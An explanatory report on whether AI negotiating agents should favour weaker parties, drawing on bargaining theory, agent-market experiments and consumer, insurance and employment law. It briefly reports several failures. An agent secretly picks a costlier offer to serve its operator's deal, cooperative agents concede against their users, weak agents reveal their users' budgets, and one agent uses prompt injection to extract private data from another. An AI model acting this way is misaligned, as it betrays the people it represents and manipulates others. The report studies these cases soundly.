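# Should AI Intermediaries Favour the Weaker Party in Unequal Transactions?

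## What would it mean for an AI intermediary to lean toward the weaker party?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that negotiates, drafts or settles something between two parties on behalf of one or both. Consumers have begun to use these systems in everyday dealings with companies. Grok Bot, a calling assistant for paying subscribers, phones businesses, waits on hold and negotiates bills, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Many companies already use AI agents to answer such calls. The two sides are seldom equal, since the company wrote the contract, hears the same complaint every day and can wait longer than a customer with one bill and little free time. This raises the question of whether an assistant should by default favour the weaker party, meaning the side with less information, fewer alternatives, less money or skill, or a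 less capable agent.

Besides bargaining over bills, an assistant can draft contracts and handle disputes and claims. Suppose a removals firm asks for a contract for a new driver but doesn't say how much notice the driver gets of a shift change. The assistant has to write a term or leave the point out. The claims it handles can be very small. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* quotes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, who used to not bother returning online purchases. Her agent now processes the returns, and she got $250 back.

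In each of these cases, the AI has to make decisions that its instructions don't cover. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this problem to implied authority in agency law, which governs people who act for others. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier, as long as the agent could reasonably understand that choice to be necessary for the task. A protective default fills the same kind of gap by favouring the weaker party unless someone with the authority to do so switches it off.

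### Whom the assistant works for

An assistant's principal is the person or company it acts for, and the counterparty is the other party to the transaction. An assistant can act for the weaker party, act for the stronger party, or mediate between them, and "leaning" toward the weaker party means something different in each role.

An assistant that acts for the weaker party, such as a tenant, favours that party simply by being loyal to it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think that agents that compare prices, negotiate terms and challenge unfair charges could shift power from platforms and firms to individual users. In practice, though, an agent may not be loyal to its user. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the more expensive offer because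 the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside the user's.

An assistant that acts for the stronger party can lean toward the weaker one only by giving up, or at least risking, something its principal might have gained. It is not always obvious that an assistant acts for the stronger party. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that Allstate, a large American insurer, plans a "personal agentic assistant" for its customers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, would class this assistant as a "bowling-shoe"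 agent, which the venue lends to the visitor, rather than a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user carries from site to site. Lent agents have better access to the venue's data and tools, but may steer the user toward the venue's interests. The difference hardly matters when a customer wants to add a second car to a policy, but it matters a great deal in a disputed claim, when the party the assistant acts for depends on whose instructions prevail.

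Some AI intermediaries stand between the parties, such as a marketplace tool that proposes a refund to buyer and seller, or a drafting assistant that two business partners share. The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* illustrates agency law's objection to serving both sides with the example of a real estate agent, who cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. A go-between avoids this conflict by representing neither party. But then loyalty cannot justify favouring the weaker party, and the stronger one may fairly ask why it should accept a go-between that does so.

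AI developers, the companies that train the models, use the word "principal" differently from this report. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith count Anthropic, the "operators" who build services on the model (called deployers here) and the end users as principals. A customer typing to a shop's assistant is therefore one of the model's principals, even though the customer is the counterparty in the bargain over the refund, where the assistant is there to look after the shop's money. The constitution lets operators limit or adjust the model's help but forbids them to use it "to actively work against the very users it's interacting with" (quoted in a forum post, *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*). It is far from obvious how hard a shop's assistant may bargain before it crosses that line.

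### Ways of being weaker

A party can be "weaker" in several ways, which call for different help. The most familiar is a lack of information. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house whose owner knows whether it is sound while the buyer does not. Because the owner of a bad house has every reason to praise it, a wary buyer offers less for any house, and the sale of a good one may fall through even though it would have suited both sides. Consumers lack information about the rules, such as what a policy covers or how long they have to return a coat, as often as they lack information about the goods.

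Other people are weak because they lack alternatives. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes an experiment with AI negotiators that includes a fictional house buyer in this position. He hopes to pay $225,000, cannot go above $235,000, and has no other seller to turn to. He lives in an apartment with small children and a wife who wants to move at once. Having an alternative helps, though less than people tend to think. Muthoo's "outside option principle" holds that an alternative improves a deal only if it beats what the bargainer would have got anyway. A seller who can expect £60,000 from one buyer gains nothing from a second buyer's firm offer of £59,000, because the threat to take it is not credible.

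The apartment and the impatient wife are examples of a separate handicap, the shortage of money and time. In Muthoo's account, patience gives a negotiator bargaining power, and poverty reduces it. Someone long out of work may take a job at almost any wage, which lets the employer keep most of what both gain from the hire. Aversion to risk also weakens a negotiator's position. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent is short of computing power rather than time, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and hold out for longer. But its principal still has to pay the rent on time. Agents also don't always respond to a principal's circumstances as a human negotiator would. In one set of trials in *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, kept settling at about $225,000 regardless of the balance of power the researchers had scripted.

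Legal skill differs from information, since a person may know they have a right but not how to enforce it. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now give mainly to the wealthy. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher raise a problem with this in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. An agent can get through terms of service that most people can't, but much of consumer law, from nutrition labels to loan cost disclosures, works by showing people facts. A consumer who relies on an agent to read them gains the agent's skill but may lose some of that protection.

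Inexperience can also make a party weaker. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade and deal with professionals who handle sales every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on records of millions of transactions could give every user the negotiating power of a frequent trader. That would narrow the gap only to the extent that the professionals' own agents improve more slowly.

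The newest handicap is a worse agent. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort the differences between parties' agents into availability (whether a party has a usable agent at all), quality and quantity. Quality includes an agent's disposition, because an aggressive manner that would be a nuisance in customer service may help in a negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace run by AI agents, people with the weaker model got worse deals and mostly did not notice. The counterparty also partly controls availability. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that insurers are opening their sales channels to consumers' agents, but with conditions, and Pattison and colleagues describe online platforms that block or degrade agents' access, often in secret.

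A party can be weaker in some ways and stronger in others. An applicant for health insurance usually has less money and experience than the insurer, but knows far more about their own symptoms, such as recent chest pains.

### From honesty to refusal

The leanings below run from mild to strong. All are illustrated with the same case, in which a company's assistant has the most to give up. A policyholder's kitchen has flooded, and the insurer's assistant is settling the claim.

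| Leaning | What the insurer's assistant does |
|---|---|
| Do not deceive | Makes no false statement about cover, deadlines or what the insurer is able to pay |
| Do not exploit a known mistake | Does not close the claim at £900 when the documents show that the policyholder dropped a zero |
| Tell the counterparty of rights it is missing | Mentions that the policy also pays for a hotel, which the policyholder has not asked for |
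| Propose protective terms | Offers a settlement that the policyholder can reopen if hidden damp appears |
| Shift the division of surplus | Offers more than the policyholder would have accepted |
| Refuse a one-sided deal | Declines to conclude a settlement far below the value of the claim, even if the policyholder would sign |

Honesty barely counts as leaning toward the weaker party, since both parties are equally entitled to it. It belongs on the ladder because a false statement does the most harm to the party least able to check it. Honesty can also help the stronger party. In Muthoo's house sale, a buyer who could trust the seller's assistant never to lie would pay the full price for a sound house, and the sale would go through.

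Honesty and the rule about mistakes only require the assistant to hold back. Mentioning the hotel means volunteering information at its principal's expense, which begins to conflict with the duty of loyalty, the duty to act in the principal's interest rather than one's own or a third party's. If the assistant works for the policyholder instead, pointing out unclaimed cover and pressing for a larger share are part of doing the job competently. Refusing the deal is harder to justify, because a client who wants the money today may have good reasons, and an assistant that blocks the deal overrules the person it serves.

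### The flooded kitchen in numbers

Suppose that the claim is worth £9,000 under the policy. The policyholder does not know this, is short of cash, and would accept £4,000. The insurer would pay up to £10,000, because a dispute would cost it staff time and legal fees on top of the claim. These two figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst deal that each would still accept. The gap between them, £6,000, is the surplus, and any settlement inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal. Where the figure lands depends on the policyholder's bargaining weight, *w*, which is the share of the surplus, between 0 and 1, that the policyholder secures:

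settlement = policyholder's reservation value + *w* × surplus

On Muthoo's account, two equally patient bargainers would probably split the surplus evenly, while a desperate bargainer would get very little of it. If the policyholder gets a quarter of the £6,000 surplus, the settlement is £4,000 + 0.25 × £6,000 = £5,500. An assistant that moved the parties to an equal split would raise it to £7,000.

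Suppose instead that the policyholder's bargaining weight stays at 0.25, but the assistant explains what the policy covers and mentions a free ombudsman, an outside body that decides such complaints. The policyholder will no longer take less than £8,000, which is the £9,000 minus something for delay and doubt. The surplus shrinks to £2,000, and the settlement becomes £8,000 + 0.25 × £2,000 = £8,500, which is £1,500 more than under the equal split. If the policyholder's minimum had stayed at £4,000, reaching £8,500 would have taken a weight of 0.75, three times the original.

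Information can therefore raise the settlement more than a changed split. In this example, it outperforms an equal split once the policyholder's reservation value passes £6,000. With the insurer's limit fixed, each extra pound on the reservation value adds (1 − *w*) pounds to the settlement, here 75p, so information is worth most to the people who bargain worst. Combining the two kinds of help raises the settlement further. An informed policyholder who got half the surplus would receive £9,000, the full value of the claim.

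The ladder ranks leanings by how far an assistant departs from hard but honest bargaining, so a milder leaning can cost the stronger party more. Telling someone about a right seems milder than giving them a bigger share, but here it costs the insurer £3,000, compared with £1,500 for the equal split.

How much of this holds outside the example depends on the policyholder's fallback. Muthoo's outside option principle gives a more cautious figure than the formula, because the insurer need only match what the ombudsman route is worth to the policyholder. The settlement would then be about £8,000, which is £1,000 above the equal split. If that route were worth only £5,000, it would change nothing under Muthoo's principle, because £5,500 was already on offer, whereas the formula would give £6,250. A policyholder who needs the money this week may also put little value on a decision that is months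 away, however well the assistant explains it. A larger share would help that person more than the explanation, as would a protective term such as an early part-payment, which makes it possible to wait.

Refusing to settle below a fixed amount is the riskiest way for an assistant to help the policyholder. If the assistant will not accept less than £7,000, and the insurer believes this, the insurer should pay, since it would rather pay that than have a dispute. Muthoo treats this as a commitment tactic, in which negotiators who cannot easily back down get better terms but risk stalemate. If the insurer's limit had been £6,500, the same floor would have prevented a settlement, whereas even a weight of 0.25 would have brought the policyholder £4,625.

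## Do people with weaker AI agents get worse deals?

In the experiments so far, the person with the weaker agent has usually paid more or received less. Most of the losses were modest, a few dollars on a second-hand item or a couple of percent on a large purchase. But the weakest models also signed contracts that left the people they represented worse off than they would have been with no deal.

### One bicycle, two prices

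Anthropic tested the question on its own staff in Project Deal. Sixty-nine employees each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then haggled on Slack and could not consult anyone before closing a deal. The goods were real, and employees later handed over the items their agents had sold, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

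The researchers ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants did not learn which one until they had filled in a survey. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Because everyone took part in all four markets, the researchers could compare the same seller's results with Opus and with Haiku, so differences between sellers in taste, stock and asking price don't affect the comparison.

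In the two mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. To isolate the effect on prices, the researchers fitted an equation to all 782 deals in the four markets. Leaving aside small differences between the markets, it amounts to this:

price = price between two Haiku agents + $2.68 (if the seller has Opus) − $2.45 (if the buyer has Opus)

Being represented by Haiku instead of Opus cost a seller about 13% of the mean price of $20.05, and a buyer about 12%. Some gaps were much wider. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 when Opus sold it and $35 when Haiku did. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

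The raw averages probably overstate the gap. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at a mean price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the equation's estimate of $2.45, because the averages also depend on which items were sold. Even that estimate may be too high. It covers only completed deals, and Anthropic concedes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, which is a different skill from negotiating the price of a given item. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice.

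### Why the losers did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were more satisfied with what Opus had obtained by about a fifth of a point out of seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The survey showed participants their results from all four markets side by side, so not seeing the deals they missed cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. In an ordinary market, not seeing the missed deal would be the most likely explanation, since someone whose bicycle sold for $38 has no way of knowing it could have sold for $65.

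Anthropic did not design the experiment to find out why, but the details suggest some reasons. The median item cost $12, and a couple of dollars either way probably matters less than whether the agent bought something its user wanted. One participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, a mistake that a lower price would not fix. People also can't easily tell when they got a worse deal, since a seller who would have taken $30 for the bicycle has no obvious reason to complain about $38.

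The survey was also small. Seventeen of the 28 participants (61%) ranked their Opus market higher, but it would have taken 20 to rule out chance by the usual standard. Some participants may well have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm. The average fairness rating of 4 also doesn't prove that everyone found the deals even, because ratings above and below 4 cancel out. Still, a disadvantage of 12% or 13% that people barely notice in a side-by-side comparison is unlikely to produce many complaints from customers who have no other deals to compare theirs with.

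### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated dealings between consumers and merchants, who are less evenly matched than office workers selling each other bicycles. Nine models played both buyer and seller, negotiating over real products that ranged from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its user's budget, and the seller's agent also had the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. All nine models are now old. The strongest included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the weakest was GPT-3.5.

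Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, giving the buyer a weaker agent raised the price by 1% to 2%, and giving the seller one lowered it by 7% to 14%. The second figure is the fall in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. A merchant with a thin margin would lose a far larger share of its profit. The average payment in these comparisons was about $1.4 million, 2% of which is nearly $30,000. The houses must therefore dominate the result, so the percentages provide little evidence about small purchases.

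The same imbalance appears with newer models in a different kind of deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, in 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for $30 apiece, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40. The agents take turns to propose a quantity and a total payment, and if they have not agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. One set of trials paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the surplus came out as follows:

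| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

A buyer who downgrades to the smaller model loses only 2.7 percentage points against a GPT-5.2 seller, while a seller who downgrades loses 14.4 points against a GPT-5.2 buyer. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly because it held out longer.

If this pattern holds more widely, a weak agent would hurt people most when they sell, such as when they trade in a car or negotiate pay for their labour as job applicants. Consumers mostly buy, so a weak agent would hurt them less in most of their deals. But the pattern may not hold more widely, since in Project Deal the penalties for weak buyers and weak sellers were almost equal.

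It is also hard to know in advance which agent is weaker. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. When it sold to OpenAI's and Google's leading models, it kept only 27%. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy but beat the other two companies' models. These differences between companies' models were as large as the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and Liang and Xu could not identify their cause. A user who picks an agent by its general test scores may therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

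### Contracts that lose money

Besides gaining less than they might have, some agents accepted deals that lost money for their principals. When Liang and Xu had each model negotiate against itself, the oldest and cheapest models did this in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject any such offer. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the best models never did.

The arithmetic shows how an agent falls into the trap. For an order of *q* units at a total payment *T*, with demand *D*, the two profits are:

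buyer's profit = $60 × average of min(*D*, *q*) − *T*

seller's profit = *T* − $30 × *q*

Revenue depends on min(*D*, *q*) because a shop cannot sell more than customers want or more than it has in stock. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40 to sell at $60 each. It sells all 40 when demand is high and fewer when demand is low, so on average it sells about 36 and takes in about $2,160. An agent that multiplies 40 by $60 expects $2,400, so it would accept a contract at $2,300 and lose about $140. Deals in which the buyer paid more than its expected revenue made up 79% of the loss-making deals. The seller's calculation is easier, and sellers made fewer mistakes.

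Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, at 20.0%. Neither model reasons step by step before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the one cheap model in the study that does, failed in 2.9% of cases. The two worst models are also the oldest, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning or age explains the difference. In either case, Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking the profit before an agent may accept a deal, which any deployer could do without changing the model.

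In the consumer simulations, the comparable failure was overspending. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, agreeing to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. Zhu and colleagues found no breaches when the budget covered the retail price, so this affected only users with less to spend. For users with large budgets, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the list price. This typically happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget and the buyer's agent disclosed it, although the buyer's agent had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary.

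### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, users could not make up for a weak model by telling their agent to bargain hard. Goods from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers. The agents do not seem to have ignored their instructions, since one that was told to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck did so through the whole market.

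Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the test with tighter controls. Staff in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. *Project Swap* then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the negotiating outcome more than the instructions did. The same method could also be used to audit an agent.

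Instructions still had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Financial Times, agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents chose books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. This is a small case of agents favouring others over their own users. Hardly anyone would mind this with free books among colleagues, but an employee probably would if their agent made the same concession over salary.

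Instructions mattered more in a much larger study. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and her colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in 182,812 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the strategy in the prompt was a major factor in the results. The two findings are easier to reconcile if a worked-out plan affects results more than an instruction about tone does. One Project Deal participant's "Negotiate hard and lowball at first" adds little that a capable model could not come up with itself. Some tactics in the competition were closer to sabotage than to haggling. In one negotiation that 凤凰网 describes, an agent tried prompt injection, planting instructions in its messages to make the other agent disclose private information. A user with a naive agent could lose to such a trick even if the agent is good at arithmetic.

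Patience is the instruction with the best-documented effect. In Liang and Xu's experiment the prompt gives each agent a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A deal in the next round is worth δ times as much to the agent as the same deal now, so an agent with a δ of 0.4 is in a great hurry. In the standard theory of alternating offers, where both sides know everything, the party that makes the first offer gets

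(1 − δ of the other party) ÷ (1 − δ of one party × δ of the other)

of the surplus. A hurried buyer (0.4) who opens against a patient seller (0.9) should get 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or about 16%. With the two values swapped, the buyer should get 0.6 ÷ 0.64, or about 94%. The agents moved in the direction that the theory predicts, though less far. Across the nine models, hurried buyers averaged 40% and patient buyers 71%.

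A human bargainer's δ reflects real circumstances such as savings and deadlines, but an agent's δ can be set in its prompt. AI agents can exchange ten offers in a few minutes, so the user's deadline gets hardly any closer while they bargain. A tenant who must move by the end of the month can therefore have an agent bargain as if there were a year left. This costs nothing and doesn't require a better model, so it is unusually attractive for someone in a weak position.

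The result calls for caution because the prompts gave both agents both discount factors, so each could take the other's patience as a fact. In a real negotiation, the landlord's agent would hear only a claim that the tenant is in no hurry, and might already know when the tenant's lease ends. Also, everything Liang and Xu varied in those trials explains only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. They call patience the strongest driver of the split because it accounts for 90% of that explained part. The rest of the variation comes from other things, including chance.

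### The person behind the agent

Project Deal compares each participant's results under one model with the same participant's results under another. That is the right way to measure the model's effect, but it can't show the effect of one participant being richer, better informed or more demanding than another. Imas and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model fixed and let different people write its instructions. According to Liang and Xu, the agents' outcomes reflected the differences between those people and even amplified them.

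This happens partly through the limits people set for their agents. The aggressive sellers in Project Deal got their extra $6 almost entirely by asking for more at the outset, and a person who does not know what an old bicycle is worth may never think to ask for more. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and they won discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than agents with the tightest budgets did. An agent that can see its user's bank balance may therefore bargain worse for a rich user than for a poor one.

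People also differ in how well they can explain what they want. Participants in Project Swap ranked ten books, which gives 45 pairs, and after a five-minute chat the agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs. Guessing would have got half right, or about five fewer pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how they traded. Someone who can describe their needs precisely would probably benefit from any agent, and a stronger model would not fully make up for a vague description.

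In one respect the agents narrowed the differences between their principals. On Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, which allows for the buyer's private knowledge of demand, a hurried buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the surplus, but the agents gave such buyers 40%. All nine models moved the split toward the middle. Similarly, in the house-sale trials in the previous section, GPT-4o-mini settled at about the same price whichever side held the power. Models like these protect a desperate party to some extent without being asked. But a company whose agent gives away part of a strong position has every reason to correct it, so weaker parties can't count on this protection lasting.

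### Would better models close the gap?

Better models have largely removed one kind of harm, in which agents agree to loss-making contracts or exceed their budgets. These errors depend on an agent's own ability, not on how it compares with the other party's agent, and today's cheap models avoid errors that were common two years ago. As capable models get cheaper, people who cannot afford the best one also benefit.

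Prices, however, depend on how good an agent is compared with the one it faces. Project Deal estimates that moving the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and moving the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so if both move, the price rises by only 23 cents. According to 凤凰网, Vaccaro says strong models could give professional negotiating skill to people who have never had the time or money to acquire it, or could add to the advantages of those with the most resources, if they are the main users. Zhu and colleagues worry about the second outcome, imagining shoppers with small models on their phones facing merchants with large ones in the cloud.

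How much that would matter depends on the other differences between the parties. In the flooded kitchen example, where the surplus was £6,000, the largest loss from downgrading a single agent in the table above (14.4 percentage points) would come to £864, whereas telling the policyholder about the cover and the ombudsman added £3,000. Shares from a simulated supply contract may not transfer to an insurance claim, but the comparison suggests that a weaker agent that knows its user's rights could do more good than a stronger negotiator that does not.

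The experiments by Anthropic, by Zhu and colleagues, and by Liang and Xu also tested agents only against other agents. They didn't include a person bargaining alone, which is the comparison many users would care about most. Someone who used to leave small refunds unclaimed may be better off with a poor agent than with none, even if the company's agent outnegotiates it every time.

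## How do consumer, insurance and employment law protect the weaker party?

Telling the policyholder with the flooded kitchen about the hotel and the ombudsman helps only because the insurer can't ignore either. Most good advice to a weaker party relies on a legal right like this. These rights differ in who protects the weaker party. A legislature may fix a term in advance, a judge may refuse to enforce one afterwards, or an independent adviser may have to explain a deal before it becomes binding. Sometimes the stronger party itself must look after the weaker one. These duties matter most for a company's AI assistant. They are rare in general consumer and employment law but well established in insurance and in British retail finance.

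### Rights that a contract cannot remove

People who buy a coat online can't try it on first, so the Consumer Rights Directive (European Union, 2022) lets them withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. Countries may extend it to 30 days for sales that begin with an uninvited visit to the buyer's home. The right doesn't cover some purchases, such as a made-to-measure suit or fresh fish. It is a mandatory rule, which means buyers cannot sign it away.

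The directive also gives the trader a reason to tell the buyer about the right to withdraw. If the trader fails to do so, the withdrawal period runs for another 12 months, and the buyer does not have to pay for wear on the goods. A trader who corrects the omission in month five, for example, shortens the period to 14 days from then. Online sellers have also had to provide a prominent withdrawal button since 19 June 2026 (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The button must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear (Better Regulation, *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts*, 2023). Similarly, a buyer owes nothing if the order button did not make clear that pressing it meant having to pay. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* notes that it is unsettled whether an AI agent can acknowledge the obligation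 to pay on its user's behalf.

Employment law relies even more on rights that people cannot give up. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids almost any agreement to give up the rights it grants, so an employee whose contract rules out statutory redundancy pay can claim it anyway. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to wages in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945). A night watchman had signed a release when his employer paid him overdue overtime, and he later sued for the extra damages that federal wage law provides. The Court let him recover them despite the release, partly because Congress had passed the law to make up for workers' weaker bargaining power.

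If workers could give up their right to the minimum wage, employers could ask every applicant to do so, and the applicants with the fewest alternatives would be most likely to agree. A mandatory rule prevents this because the minimum applies whatever the worker's reservation value, the lowest wage they would accept.

In consumer insurance, Parliament instead reduced what the weaker party has to do. English law long treated the insurer as the side that needed protection, because applicants know more about their own health or house. Applicants had to volunteer every fact that would influence a prudent insurer, and the insurer could void the whole policy over a single omission. But most consumers do not know which facts matter to an insurer. The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, in force since April 2013, replaced the old duty with a duty to take reasonable care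 not to misrepresent anything. The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* explains that consumers now only have to take care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately. Whether they took enough care depends partly on how clear those questions were.

The Act also fits the penalty to the mistake. If a consumer was careless, and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer pays a reduced share of the claim:

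share paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose the policyholder with the flooded kitchen carelessly left out an earlier leak when applying, and paid £300 for a policy that should have cost £400. The insurer pays 75% of the £9,000 claim, or £6,750. Under the old rule it could have paid nothing. It can still refuse the whole claim if the policyholder lied, or if it would never have issued the policy had it known about the leak. It cannot write stricter terms into the policy.

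Under another part of the Act, if a broker records an answer wrongly, the loss falls on whichever side the broker was acting for. A broker who promises impartial advice normally acts for the consumer, while one whom the insurer has expressly authorised to collect the answers acts for the insurer. By that logic, a chatbot on an insurer's own website would presumably count as acting for the insurer, even if the insurer calls it "personal".

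### What judges do with one-sided contracts

Because legislatures cannot list every unfair term in advance, the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) sets a general test for contracts between businesses and consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The test covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, and a trader who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets a seller keep the buyer's deposit if the buyer cancels but gives the buyer no equivalent sum if the seller cancels. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without that term.

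In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice said that a court judging good faith should consider whether a trader dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. A drafting assistant could fairly easily apply the same test to each clause before including it.

If the contract states the price in plain language, a judge cannot use the test to decide whether the product was worth it, although member states may adopt stricter rules. The test therefore covers most of the small print but not how the price divides the surplus. It may also give less protection to people whose agents negotiate for them. If a shopper's agent has genuinely negotiated a cancellation clause, that clause probably falls outside the test, even if the agent negotiated it badly.

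When a term is unclear, the directive requires the reading that favours the consumer. Suppose the policy pays for a hotel while the home is "unfit to live in", and the insurer argues that a house without a kitchen is still fit to live in. If both readings are plausible, the insurer must pay for the hotel. The rule does not apply when a consumer organisation asks a court to stop a company using a standard term, because the generous reading could make a vague term look fair and let the company keep using it.

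American courts read insurance policies in much the same way, under a doctrine called *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts it forward". Inequality matters here because, as Fett (1992) explains in *The Reasonable Expectations Doctrine*, negotiating each policy individually would be too expensive for insurers, so customers must accept the standard form or go without cover. According to *Judge-Made Law and Judge-Made Insurance*, courts often seem to search for an ambiguity that they can hold against the insurer. However, *The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal* notes that courts in the same state read some ambiguous provisions in favour of coverage and others against it.

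Robert Keeton, a law professor, argued in a 1970 article that a different principle explained many of these decisions. He thought courts were honouring policyholders' reasonable expectations of their cover, even where a painstaking study of the policy would have shown those expectations to be wrong. As *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* points out, a judge who does this is no longer interpreting the policy, because the principle can override clear wording.

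Open Casebook's *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual Insurance Co* presents the classic example, a 1985 Minnesota case. The policy covered burglary only if there were visible marks of a break-in on the outside of the building, and the thieves who stole the company's chemicals left none. The court made the insurer pay anyway, because an ordinary buyer of burglary cover would not expect such a restriction. Few courts now go this far. According to Open Casebook, Texas does not recognise the strong form of the doctrine, and even the Restatement of liability insurance law, an influential summary by American legal scholars, rejects it. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Max True Plastering Co. v. United States Fidelity & Guaranty Co* (1996) took a middle course, applying the doctrine to ambiguous policies and to exclusions hidden in obscure language.

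Judges can also refuse to enforce a contract because it is unconscionable. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Williams was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government. Over several years she bought $1,800 worth of household goods from Walker-Thomas on instalments and paid $1,400 of it. Her last purchase was a $514.95 stereo, which the store sold her even though the back of the contract listed her monthly income and the name of her social worker. When she fell behind, the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

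It relied on a clause that spread each payment across all her purchases in proportion to what she still owed on them. She owed $164 on older goods before she bought the stereo and about $678 in total afterwards. If she had then paid another $164, enough to clear the older debt, the clause would have credited only about $40 to the older goods and the rest to the stereo, leaving her owing about $124 on things she had bought years before. She could not fully own any of her purchases until she had paid for all of them.

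The lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help. The appeals court held that courts can refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Very unequal bargaining power can show a lack of meaningful choice, as can fine print that the weaker party had no real chance to understand. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contracts met this test.

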